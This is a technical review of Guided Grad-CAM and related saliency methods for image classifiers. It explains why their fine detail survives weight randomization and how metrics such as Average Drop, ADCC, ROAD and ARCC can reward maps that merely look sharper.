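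So none of the three studies tests whether the fine detail reflects how the model makes its predictions. Later experiments that replaced the learned weights with random ones give reason to doubt that it does. The 2025 heart study justifies using Guided Grad-CAM by citing earlier work in which the highlighted parts of the recordings matched features that medical experts consider relevant. This match makes the pictures plausible to a cardiologist, but a method that traces prominent shapes in any recording could also produce it.

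## Why the detail in Guided Grad-CAM does not depend on the learned weights

If the fine lines in a Guided Grad-CAM picture came from what the network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers would change them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heatmap methods by replacing the weights this way and computing the heatmaps again. A method whose output hardly changes is weight-insensitive. It can't show what a network has learned, because it gives much the same picture for a network that has learned nothing.

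### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the layer that outputs the class scores and works back towards the image, so each step leaves fewer layers with learned weights. Independent randomization randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others.

A further test, data randomization, trains a new network on the training images with shuffled labels until it predicts more than 95% of those labels correctly. The network can only do this by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones.

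They ran the weight tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They shuffled labels only for the small networks. Besides looking at the maps, they compared them with four scores:

- The rank correlation measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order.
- A second rank correlation does the same after dropping the minus signs.
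- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern in small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and averages the results.
- The HOG score compares the directions of edges in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in any network, no matter how many layers were randomized together, and barely changed when a single layer was randomized alone. In a separate example, a trained bone-age network and a completely random one produced almost indistinguishable guided images of a hand X-ray. A radiologist therefore cannot learn from the outlined bones how the trained network estimates age.

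With shuffled labels, the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. The guided pictures also changed, but they still had positive values over most of the digit. Someone who saw only these guided pictures could easily take them for sensible explanations.

### Why a random network returns the photo

The gradient of a convolutional network can highlight edges in an image without any training. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that sums the responses of a single 3 by 3 filter after a ReLU. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the surrounding positions where the filter is active. Inside a uniform area, the filter is active everywhere or nowhere, so all pixels get the same value. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, which changes the gradient.

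With many random filters, guided backpropagation recovers nearly the whole photo. Nie and colleagues proved this for what they call a three-layer network: the image, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that gives the class scores. Write $x_j$ for the patch of the photo under the filters at position $j$, $w_i$ for filter $i$, and $V^c_{ij}$ for the weight between that filter's response at that position and class $c$. The class score is

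$$y^c = \sum_{i,j} V^c_{ij} \, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x_j)$$

On the way back, the guided rule keeps only positive $V^c_{ij}$ and active filters. At position $j$, the picture therefore receives

$$b_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{ReLU}(V^c_{ij}) \; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot x_j > 0] \; w_i$$

and the full guided picture is the sum of these pieces, each in its own place.

The theorem assumes that all weights are independent draws from a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the number of filters $N$ is large. The sum is then close to $N$ times its average. Since $V$ and $w$ are independent, the average of the product is the product of two averages:

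$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(V)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w \cdot x_j > 0] \, w\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The second average is the heart of the proof. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all point at least partly towards the patch. When they are averaged, their sideways parts cancel and the part along the patch remains. The result is

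$$b_j \approx \frac{N \sigma^2}{2\pi} \, \frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The right-hand side depends on the image patch but not on the class. At each position, the result is the patch at that position, scaled to a fixed length.

A patch of two numbers is enough to show the effect of the guided rule. Let the patch be (1, 0) and the active filters (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with class weights of 1, −1 and 1. The plain gradient is the weighted sum of the filters, (1, −1.41), which points 55 degrees away from the patch. The guided rule drops the filter with the negative weight and gives (1.71, −0.71), which is about 23 degrees away. With more filters on both sides of the patch's direction, the remaining tilt averages out.

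Nie and colleagues get an exact copy of the photo from the patches by also assuming that all patches have the same length $\lVert x_j \rVert$ and ignoring the image's borders. Real patches differ in length, and dividing each patch by its length makes patches with small values stronger relative to the others. For every class, the picture is then a copy of the photo with its local contrast evened out.

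Neither of the other backward rules recovers the photo in this network. The plain gradient keeps the negative values of $V$, so the first average is zero and only noise remains. Deconvolution keeps the inactive filters, so the second average is zero. Adding max pooling makes deconvolution behave much like guided backpropagation, because the largest value in a window nearly always comes from an active filter.

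The number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of 1,000 filters. In their experiments, far fewer were enough for a recognisable cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave only noise, because each unit has a weight for each of the 150,528 numbers in the photo. Even 70,000 units, on a photo shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. The sharpness of guided backpropagation therefore depends heavily on the filters being small, which is a design choice rather than something the network learns.

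In a deeper network, the gradient from the layers above replaces $V$. Nie and colleagues argue that in a network with random weights, this gradient also behaves roughly like independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, so the calculation at the first layer stays the same. A VGG-16 with random weights reproduced every fine detail of their cat photo.

### What training changes

After training, the filters no longer point in all directions. Those in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so uniform patches activate few of them and disappear from the guided backpropagation image. Later layers remove more patches, including much of the background. The image from a trained VGG-16 therefore shows the animal's contours instead of the whole photo. A simple edge detector that Nie and colleagues tried gave a slightly different result, because it also marked background edges that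 guided backpropagation left out.

This filtering hardly depends on the class. In the trained VGG-16, the weights leading into two different units of the first fully connected layer had almost the same distribution. Nie and colleagues conclude that every unit in this layer sends back nearly the same picture $F(x)$. The class only determines how much each unit contributes, and a mixture of identical pictures with positive weights is again the same picture:

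$$B^c \approx F(x) \quad \text{for every class } c$$

Similar weight distributions don't prove that the pictures are similar, because two units can have the same weights in a different arrangement. The experiments are better evidence for the conclusion. On 10,000 ImageNet photos, the pictures for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation than with plain gradients. A tiny change to a photo of a panda made the network classify it as a "busby" (a tall fur hat), but the guided backpropagation picture stayed almost the same.

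Nie and colleagues also loaded only some of VGG-16's learned weights and left the rest random:

| Layers with learned weights | Guided backpropagation picture |
|---|---|
| None | Every fine detail of the photo |
| Up to conv5_1 | Almost the same as with all layers trained |
| All except conv1_1 | Blurry |
| All except conv3_1 | Clean, but with much of the background |
| All except conv5_1 | Clean, without the background |

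The detail in a Guided Grad-CAM image depends on some of the learned weights. The early convolutional layers determine which edges and textures appear, while the fully connected layers, which turn the features into a class, make almost no difference. Two networks with similar early filters would produce much the same lines even if one classified cats and dogs and the other classified indoor and outdoor scenes.

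### What the product inherits

Putting $F(x)$ in place of the guided picture in the formula for Guided Grad-CAM gives

$$G^c \approx F(x) \odot \mathrm{up}(L^c)$$

The class now appears only in the second factor, so whatever distinguishes the pictures for two classes is as coarse as the Grad-CAM grid.

The region that Grad-CAM highlights can still be informative. If a network recognises a disease by a letter that the X-ray machine prints in the corner, the Grad-CAM map may highlight that corner, and Guided Grad-CAM then shows a readable letter. The readable letter helps the viewer, but laying the Grad-CAM map over the output of an edge detector would have the same effect.

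Adebayo and colleagues tested how much of a saliency map comes from edges by setting everything in a photo except its edges to zero. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same. This result alone is weak evidence, because a network that relied on edges could also produce it. Together with the results from random networks, it suggests that the edges in the photo determine the lines in the map.

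*Trustworthy Machine Learning* extends its criticism of guided backpropagation to Guided Grad-CAM because the latter is the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and it calls both methods essentially edge detectors. That description is too strong for Guided Grad-CAM, because the Grad-CAM factor selects which edges appear. *CAMERAS* explains more precisely that some methods for sharpening coarse maps fail these tests because what they combine no longer comes purely from the original model.

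### Why the scores missed changes in the region

Adebayo and colleagues reported no change in Guided Grad-CAM, even though the product has to change if the guided factor stays the same and the Grad-CAM factor changes. In their SSIM scores for Inception v3, Grad-CAM itself was also among the maps that changed least, alongside the two guided methods, although it passed the test overall.

A software error accounts for part of this. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different guided pictures from the same kind of test and traced the difference to a bug in the earlier code. The bug had kept the pictures from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers. In their own test on VGG-16, the guided picture still didn't change when the last layer was random. The method therefore does fail to reflect the last layer's weights, but the claim that nothing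 changes at any depth is too strong, and it conflicts with the blurry picture that Nie and colleagues got from a random first layer.

Part of the answer may lie in how the two factors vary. The guided picture jumps between bright lines and near-black gaps, while the Grad-CAM map changes gently. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Let $s_B$ and $s_L$ be the standard deviations of the logarithms of the guided and Grad-CAM values across the pixels. Suppose randomization leaves the guided picture alone and replaces the Grad-CAM map with a completely unrelated one. If neither Grad-CAM map is related to the guided picture, the correlation between the old and the new product, on the logarithmic scale, is

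$$\frac{s_B^2}{s_B^2 + s_L^2}$$

Suppose two Guided Grad-CAM products share the same guided backpropagation map, but their Grad-CAM maps are uncorrelated with it and with each other. If the guided map's standard deviation on a log scale is three times that of each Grad-CAM map, the log magnitudes of the two products have a correlation of 0.9. The products therefore look alike and rank the pixels in almost the same order. This holds only where both Grad-CAM maps are above zero, because a product is blank wherever its Grad-CAM map is zero.

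SSIM adds a separate problem. It scores each window by multiplying two factors, one for average brightness and one for pattern. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the two maps in the window and $q$ is their covariance, the pattern factor is

$$\frac{2q + c}{v_A + v_B + c}$$

The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. It is 0.0036 with the usual settings and values between −1 and 1. The variances in a smooth map are smaller than this, so the constant determines the result.

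Inception v3's last grid has 8 by 8 cells for a photo 299 pixels wide, so the cells are about 37 pixels apart. If two neighbouring cells differ by 0.5, the enlarged map changes by about 0.013 per pixel, so its variance in a 5-pixel window is only 0.00036.

| Patterns in the two windows | Pattern factor of SSIM |
|---|---|
| Unrelated noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Two smooth slopes at right angles | 0.83 |
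| Two smooth slopes in opposite directions | 0.67 |

Two slopes that run in opposite directions have a correlation of −1, but SSIM treats them as fairly similar.

Sparse maps also get high SSIM scores, because a window that is blank in both maps scores 1. Suppose the Grad-CAM map covers one fifth of the photo before randomization and a non-overlapping fifth afterwards. The remaining 60% is blank both times, so the average SSIM is about 0.6, whereas the rank correlation is −0.25 if all hot pixels are equally hot. Blank windows also raise the SSIM of Guided Grad-CAM, which is blank wherever its Grad-CAM factor is.

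Adebayo and colleagues tested their four scores on unrelated maps by comparing gradient-based maps of 50 photos with random masks. All four scores were within 0.005 of zero. But every pair included a mask full of noise, so the test could not show how two unrelated smooth maps would score. Comparing the Grad-CAM maps of two different photos would have been a better baseline.

Noisy maps, by contrast, have an advantage in randomization tests that use SSIM. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* that, when average brightness is fixed and correlation isn't negative, uncorrelated noise has the lowest expected SSIM. A low score counts as passing, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would do very well. Plain gradients resemble noise in deep networks, which helps them pass. SSIM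 therefore can't be used to rank a noisy gradient map against a smooth Grad-CAM map.

The measured similarity between maps also depends on whether their signs are kept. Gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel by its own gradient, still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. Its rank correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values, but the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

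### Later theories and the methods they cover

The image-recovery theorem applies to guided backpropagation and, with max pooling, deconvolution. Sixt and colleagues studied a wider group of methods that also change the backward pass. Their main theorem is about a rule that distributes relevance among a unit's inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Relevance-CAM, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use this rule.

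This rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector toward the same direction. Suppose a network has two units per layer. The first unit passes 75% of its relevance to the first unit below and 25% to the second, and the second unit does the reverse. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit and class B with all of it on the second. After one layer, the first unit holds 75% of the relevance for A and 25% for B. After five layers, it holds 51.6% and 48.4%, so the two maps are almost the same.

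On VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Relevance-CAM makes the maps more class-discriminative by starting with positive relevance for one class and negative relevance for the others. But according to Sixt and colleagues, who examined similar corrections, the convergence remains. Relevance-CAM is less affected because it stops at the target layer, so the product is shorter when that layer is late. The risk should be greatest at the first stage of ResNet-50, though the zebra and elephant example suggests that some class information survives even there.

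The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its matrices have negative entries and the ReLU on the gradient means the backward pass is no longer a plain matrix product. Sixt and colleagues rely on the earlier image-recovery argument for this method.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a single explanation for these methods. They define alignment as the cosine of the angle between the heatmap and the photo, treating both as vectors. Each rule they study discards terms that would move the backward signal away from the activations of the layer below, so the signal comes to resemble those activations. At the bottom of the network, the activations are the photo itself, so the heatmap comes to resemble the photo.

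Zheng and colleagues' version of the recovery theorem requires random filters to be equally likely to point in any direction, but their weights need not follow a bell curve. In deeper networks, the original proof doesn't carry over from layer to layer, because once the signal resembles the activations, the two are no longer independent. Zheng and colleagues prove instead that a signal well aligned with the activations at one layer produces a better-aligned signal at the layer below than random weighting would. The proof assumes that filters have equal length and are at right angles to one another. This is nearly true of a random VGG-16 but less so of a trained one, whose heatmaps are less aligned with the photo.

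| Method | Image recovery | Convergence to one direction | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deconvolution | With max pooling | No | Not analysed |
| RectGrad, which keeps only the largest contributions | No | No | Yes |
| LRP with positive contributions, deep Taylor decomposition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No |

None of these theories applies to the region in Guided Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM uses ordinary gradients.

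Zheng and colleagues view the heatmaps more favorably than earlier researchers did, interpreting them as the input information that the network uses. They found that removing most of the weights in the upper layers damaged the heatmaps much more than randomizing those weights. This shows that the heatmaps depend on having enough working connections, but not that they depend on the learned values, since random values worked nearly as well. If the heatmap is the same for every class, it can at most show what information gets through the network, not which part of that information decided between two classes.

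### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the original results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should highlight it, and a random one may well do so too. Similar heatmaps would then reflect the task and not a fault in the method. ImageNet photos with a single object in the middle could have a similar effect.

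In some tasks, the right answer depends on only part of the image. One such task placed two small ImageNet photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation images highlighted the espresso, while those from a network with random weights, and from one without the extra training, highlighted both photos, so guided backpropagation passed the test on this task.

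The result disproves the claim that guided pictures never depend on the learned weights. But it fits the account by Nie and colleagues, in which trained convolutional layers filter out some patches regardless of class. Baboons never determine the label in this task, so the network can learn to suppress them at any layer. The examples don't establish whether the picture would change if the target class were "acorn" instead of "espresso". They also separate two whole objects, which the Grad-CAM factor can often do on its own. Defending the lines in Guided Grad-CAM would require a task in which two features of the same object compete, such as the handle and the rim of a cup.

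Binder and colleagues object to the cascading randomization test itself, because it leaves the lower layers intact at first. If these layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, so a correct heatmap must stay blank at that pixel even when the upper layers are randomized. In a VGG-16 with random upper layers, their LRP maps still marked faces and the outline of a fish and left out grass and the surface of a lake. The same reasoning applies to Grad-CAM, where a cell whose channels are all zero stays at zero with any channel weights.

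Each block in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so much of the signal bypasses a layer with random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. A heatmap that changed completely would have overstated how much the network had changed.

These are good reasons not to require that the maps change completely, and not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They don't explain why guided pictures remain readable in a completely random network, or why they stay the same for a different class in a trained one.

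Binder and colleagues also note that guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients in a test that blurred 15-pixel-wide patches of the photo and measured the effect on the network's output. A plausible explanation from Zheng and colleagues is that high values mark places where many units are active, so removing those places disrupts almost any decision. Guided backpropagation is therefore a reasonable guide to where the photo contains usable information, but a test with patches that wide can't confirm individual lines in its output.

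A repetition of cascading randomization in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations as well as the maps. It treats each calculation as a probability distribution over paths from the output back through the network. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it uses the Hellinger distance

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\text{paths}} \sqrt{P \, Q}}$$

which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no path in common. Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel, and randomization changes their shares from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%. The distance is 0.63, but the pixel gets the same total, so the heatmap doesn't change at all.

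In the experiments, the distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomized and then stayed near its level for completely random networks. The heatmaps kept some structure, however. After all layers of VGG-16 were randomized, one form of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.34 and a HOG score of 0.46 with its original map. For individual images, the two kinds of comparison were almost unrelated.

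The paper studied plain gradients and LRP, so its results don't apply directly to Guided Grad-CAM. They do show that a method can use the learned weights at every step and still produce a picture that shows little of their influence. The paper concludes that the maps themselves still fail, and the map is the only part that a viewer sees.

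## Testing whether a sharper map is a more accurate one

Randomizing a network's weights can reveal that a map doesn't depend on what the network has learned, but it can't show which of two maps better marks the evidence for a decision. To compare maps, researchers usually hide parts of the image and measure how the network's confidence changes. Many of these scores also depend on how much of the image the map highlights, so sharpening a map can change its score even if the map marks the evidence no more accurately.

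### Average Drop, Complexity and Coherency

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced Average Drop together with Grad-CAM++. They multiply the photo by the heatmap, pixel by pixel, and measure how much confidence the network loses. With $y$ for the confidence in the class on the full photo and $o$ for the confidence on the masked one, the drop for one photo is

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y}$$

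The score is the average over all photos. If the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. The formula in Domeniconi and colleagues' paper divides by $o$ instead, which would make the same drop 100%, so the two papers' values may not be comparable.

Average Drop rewards broad maps, and a map of all ones gets a perfect score because it leaves the photo unchanged. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0. With VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photos, its Average Drop was 0.15%, compared with 66.42% for Grad-CAM and 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best real method they tested.

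They therefore added two more scores. Complexity is the average heat over the $N$ pixels of a map $L$ whose values run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Cmx} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} L_p$$

A map with half its pixels at 1 and the rest at 0 has a Complexity of 0.5. Lower scores are better, so an empty map gets the best score regardless of what the network relied on.

Coherency measures whether the map is stable. The test masks the photo with the map $L$, computes a second map $L'$ from the masked photo, and takes the correlation $r$ between the two. Poppi and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

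$$\text{Chn} = \frac{r(L, L') + 1}{2}$$

A correlation of 0.8 gives a Coherency of 0.9. A map that never changes gets a perfect score, even if it is unrelated to the photo. Fake-CAM needs its one zero pixel to get that score, because the correlation is undefined for a completely uniform map.

ADCC combines the three scores in a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of its parts is low:

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Chn}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{Cmx}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{AD}}}$$

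Fake-CAM's map has high values almost everywhere, so $1 - \text{Cmx}$ is close to zero and its ADCC is 0.01%, compared with 53.52% for Grad-CAM on the same network. Couairon and colleagues also emphasise ADCC as the combined score for JAFAR, whose lead over bilinear interpolation came almost entirely from maps that highlight less of the image.

### ROAD and ARCC

ROAD (Remove and Debias), from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, removes pixels in two orders: hottest first and coldest first. If the map is right, removing the hottest pixels should lower the confidence quickly, and removing the coldest ones should hardly affect it. Domeniconi and colleagues turn this into one number per photo. With $f_{\text{hot}}(k)$ for the confidence after removing the hottest fraction $k$ of the pixels, and $f_{\text{cold}}(k)$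 for the coldest,

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{k} \left[ f_{\text{cold}}(k) - f_{\text{hot}}(k) \right], \qquad k = 0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.8$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 when the coldest pixels are removed first, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 when the hottest are removed first. The differences are 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the ROAD score, which is their mean, is 0.475.

Filling removed pixels with a single colour leaves holes whose shape can reveal the class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on the shapes of such holes in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos. ROAD therefore fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct ones and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. The two removal orders' rankings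 of eight heatmap methods were unrelated with a fixed colour, but their correlation rose to about 0.6 with the new fill.

ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so making a map broader or narrower doesn't change its score if the order stays the same. But steps of 20% are large. In a 224 by 224 photo, the first step removes 10,035 pixels, about as many as in a square 100 pixels wide. ROAD removes them all at once, so rearranging the heat among them doesn't change the score. A blob around a small bird can therefore get the same ROAD score as a map that traces the bird exactly, if the hottest fifth of the photo is the same in both.

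*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) explains classifiers of very large images, where the relevant evidence may fill less than 0.01% of the image. The first of several equal steps could remove all of that evidence, so the paper uses logarithmically spaced steps. For ordinary 224-pixel photos, it uses steps of 1%, or 502 pixels.

ROAD's fill may also put fine maps at a disadvantage. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the fill nearly restores an isolated pixel but wipes out the middle of a large patch. Removing thin lines or scattered specks probably changes the photo less than removing the same number of pixels in one block.

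Domeniconi and colleagues built their own score, ARCC, by putting ROAD in the place of Average Drop:

$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Chn}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{Cmx}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

A toy example shows how these scores change when a map only looks sharper. Suppose a map's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cubing every value keeps the pixels in the same order but lowers the average heat from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose also that the confidence is 0.8 on the full photo, 0.76 with the original map as a mask and 0.68 with the cubed one, and that Coherency is 0.9 for both maps.

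| Score | Original map | Cubed map | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | 5% | 15% | lower |
| Complexity | 0.50 | 0.25 | lower |
| Coherency | 0.90 | 0.90 | higher |
| ROAD | 0.475 | 0.475 | higher |
| ADCC | 0.72 | 0.83 | higher |
| ARCC | 0.58 | 0.66 | higher |

Cubing a map's values improves both combined scores, even though taking cube roots would recover the original map. A gain of 0.08 in ARCC therefore doesn't necessarily mean a map is more accurate.

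### Three maps that explain nothing

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues computed the scores for three deliberately meaningless maps, using 1,000 ImageNet photos and the same four networks as in their tests of RefineCAM. The first map gave every pixel a random value between 0 and 1. The second, like Fake-CAM, was 1 everywhere except for one pixel at 0. The third, HalfCAM, was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1.

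HalfCAM, a meaningless map, had Average Drop and ADCC values comparable to those of real methods, but all three meaningless maps scored low on ROAD and ARCC.

The formula for ADCC shows why HalfCAM does so well. Multiplying a photo by 0.5 weakens it evenly, and a network can often still recognise the object. HalfCAM never changes, so its Coherency is 1, and its Complexity is 0.5. If the confidence doesn't fall at all, then

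$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 + 1} = 0.75$$

For comparison, Poppi and colleagues measured an ADCC of 0.70 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 and 0.75 on ResNet-50. The test rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. Because the two odd pixels are already at 0 and 1, rescaling leaves the other pixels at 0.5.

ROAD should give HalfCAM a low score because nearly all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied. The order of removal is then arbitrary, so the two orders should do about equal damage. If ROAD is 0.02, ARCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06.

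This is a good reason to prefer ROAD to Average Drop, but it is an easy test because none of the three maps ranks the pixels usefully. A metric can rate all three poorly and still not distinguish an accurate outline from a blob in the right place.

### Images where the evidence is known

A harder test needs images for which researchers know what the network used. An outline of the object doesn't show this, because the network may rely on something else. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* reports cases in which networks predicted well but their heatmaps had almost no precision against the annotated regions.

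Domeniconi and colleagues made such images by placing circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The networks had to classify each image by which of the six shapes it contained. Colour, rotation, size and position varied at random, and some shapes were very small, which makes them hard for a coarse map to locate. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class, and the test images used backgrounds absent from the training set. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied on the shapes.

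The researchers then made maps with ten methods. Five were class activation methods, applied at the end of each network's earliest stage. They compared each map $L$ with the true mask $T$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(L, T) = \frac{\sum_p L_p T_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p L_p^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p T_p^2}}$$

For a filled square 20 pixels wide, a map that evenly covers a surrounding square 32 pixels wide, the size of one cell on a 7 by 7 grid, scores 400/(32 × 20) = 0.625. A map that evenly covers a square 64 pixels wide scores 0.31. This measure clearly separates a tight map from a loose one, unlike ROAD with its large steps.

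They also used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds for which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) combined different beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings into 50 invented species. Researchers can delete a part, run the network again, and take the change in the class score as that part's true importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the edited images resemble ones the network was trained on. The FunnyBirds score averages three measures: whether the map marks the parts the network needs, whether the heat on each part matches its measured effect, and whether the map for another class marks that class's parts.

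A good score should be high for maps that match the known evidence. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore correlated each score with the cosine similarity on the shapes and with the FunnyBirds score on the birds. ARCC had the highest correlation on the shapes, while ARCC and ROAD did about equally well on FunnyBirds. Average Drop, one of the most widely used scores, had the lowest correlation on both datasets.

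ARCC's lead on the shapes may come largely from its size term. Cosine similarity and ARCC both fall when heat spreads beyond the shape, while ROAD is unaffected by the spread if the pixels are in the right order. FunnyBirds scores whole parts rather than detail within a wing, and there the size term brought no clear advantage. A term that favours sparse maps helps when the true evidence is small and compact, but it could mislead when a network uses a whole landscape.

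Another limitation is that the networks may not have used the whole shape, although their 99% accuracy shows that they used at least part of it. If a network recognises a triangle by one corner, a map that marks only that corner is correct. But if the corner makes up a quarter of the triangle's pixels, the map's cosine similarity is only 0.5. Domeniconi and colleagues also acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes, and they plan to add other objects and partly hidden ones.

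They also use ARCC to evaluate their own method, RefineCAM. The multiplication in RefineCAM concentrates the heat much as cubing does, so ARCC's size term favours it from the start. Scoring RefineCAM against the true masks of the shapes would have been a more independent test, but they report only its ARCC on ImageNet photos.

### Checking a sharpened map

Since each score has its own bias, it is safer to test a map made to look sharper with several checks that can fail for different reasons. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) does this on a small scale, checking its Grad-CAM maps with deletion and insertion curves and by randomizing the weights.

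The test should compare the sharpened map with the unsharpened one for the same network, photos and class. The unsharpened map should be the usual one from the last layer, because a poor map from an early layer is too easy to beat. The test should keep or remove the same number of pixels for both maps, in steps about as small as the detail that sharpening adds.

Scoring rules that make allowances for coarse maps can hide the difference being tested. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) extends the target by 15 pixels in the Pointing Game to compare coarse and fine maps fairly. This makes sense for testing whether a map locates an object, but not for testing whether it follows the object's outline.

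The comparison should also include maps made without the network. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested maps for a network that detects AI-generated photos, including photos with one edited region. The peak of a plain edge map fell inside the edited region 65% of the time, more often than the peak from any method that gave a usable map for every photo. When they blurred the regions each map marked as hottest, no Grad-CAM variant, including LayerCAM, lowered the network's score clearly more than a random map did. Their network was a vision transformer, so these results may not hold for convolutional networks. A useful control for a sharpened map is the coarse map multiplied by an edge map. If the control scores just as well, the sharpening method has added nothing beyond the photo's edges.

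The choice of fill can decide the outcome. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed patches from breast MRI scans, hottest first, and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, HiResCAM 0.358 and a random order 0.355, so the maps seemed no more useful than a random order. When they instead made the network, another vision transformer, ignore the removed patches, the scores were 0.336, 0.417 and 0.512 respectively. Grad-CAM scored best even though its maps looked more diffuse. Kuturin and colleagues found that the advantage of one group of methods reversed when they replaced blur with an average colour. A sharpened map should keep its lead under at least two kinds of fill.

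The second check is to randomize the classifier's weights and see whether the fine detail in the map changes. If a separate upsampler adds the detail, it should keep its trained weights, because the check is meant to show whether the classifier affects the detail. Subtracting a blurred copy from each map isolates the fine detail, which one can then correlate wherever both maps are hot. Comparing whole maps could miss unchanged detail, since the hot region can move while the lines inside it stay the same. If the detail stays the same, it comes from the photo or the upsampler. A change isn't enough to show that the detail is accurate, because pure noise would change too.

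The third check is to compute the heatmap for another class, preferably one that the model could confuse with the first, such as "Persian cat" instead of "tiger cat" for the same animal. The coarse map alone can separate a cat from a dog, so comparing those two classes wouldn't test the fine detail.

Poolpol and colleagues show how much a map's score can depend on whether the map is class-specific. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all classes, the area under the curve rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. For HiResCAM it hardly changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. Their averaged versions also used absolute gradients, so the loss of class information may not explain all of Grad-CAM's rise. They recommend comparing class-specific maps only with each other, and maps that ignore the class only with each other.

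The fourth check is to average the sharpened map over blocks the size of a coarse cell, or blur it by a similar amount, and then score it again. This removes the fine detail, so if the score stays the same, the detail contributed nothing that the score can measure.

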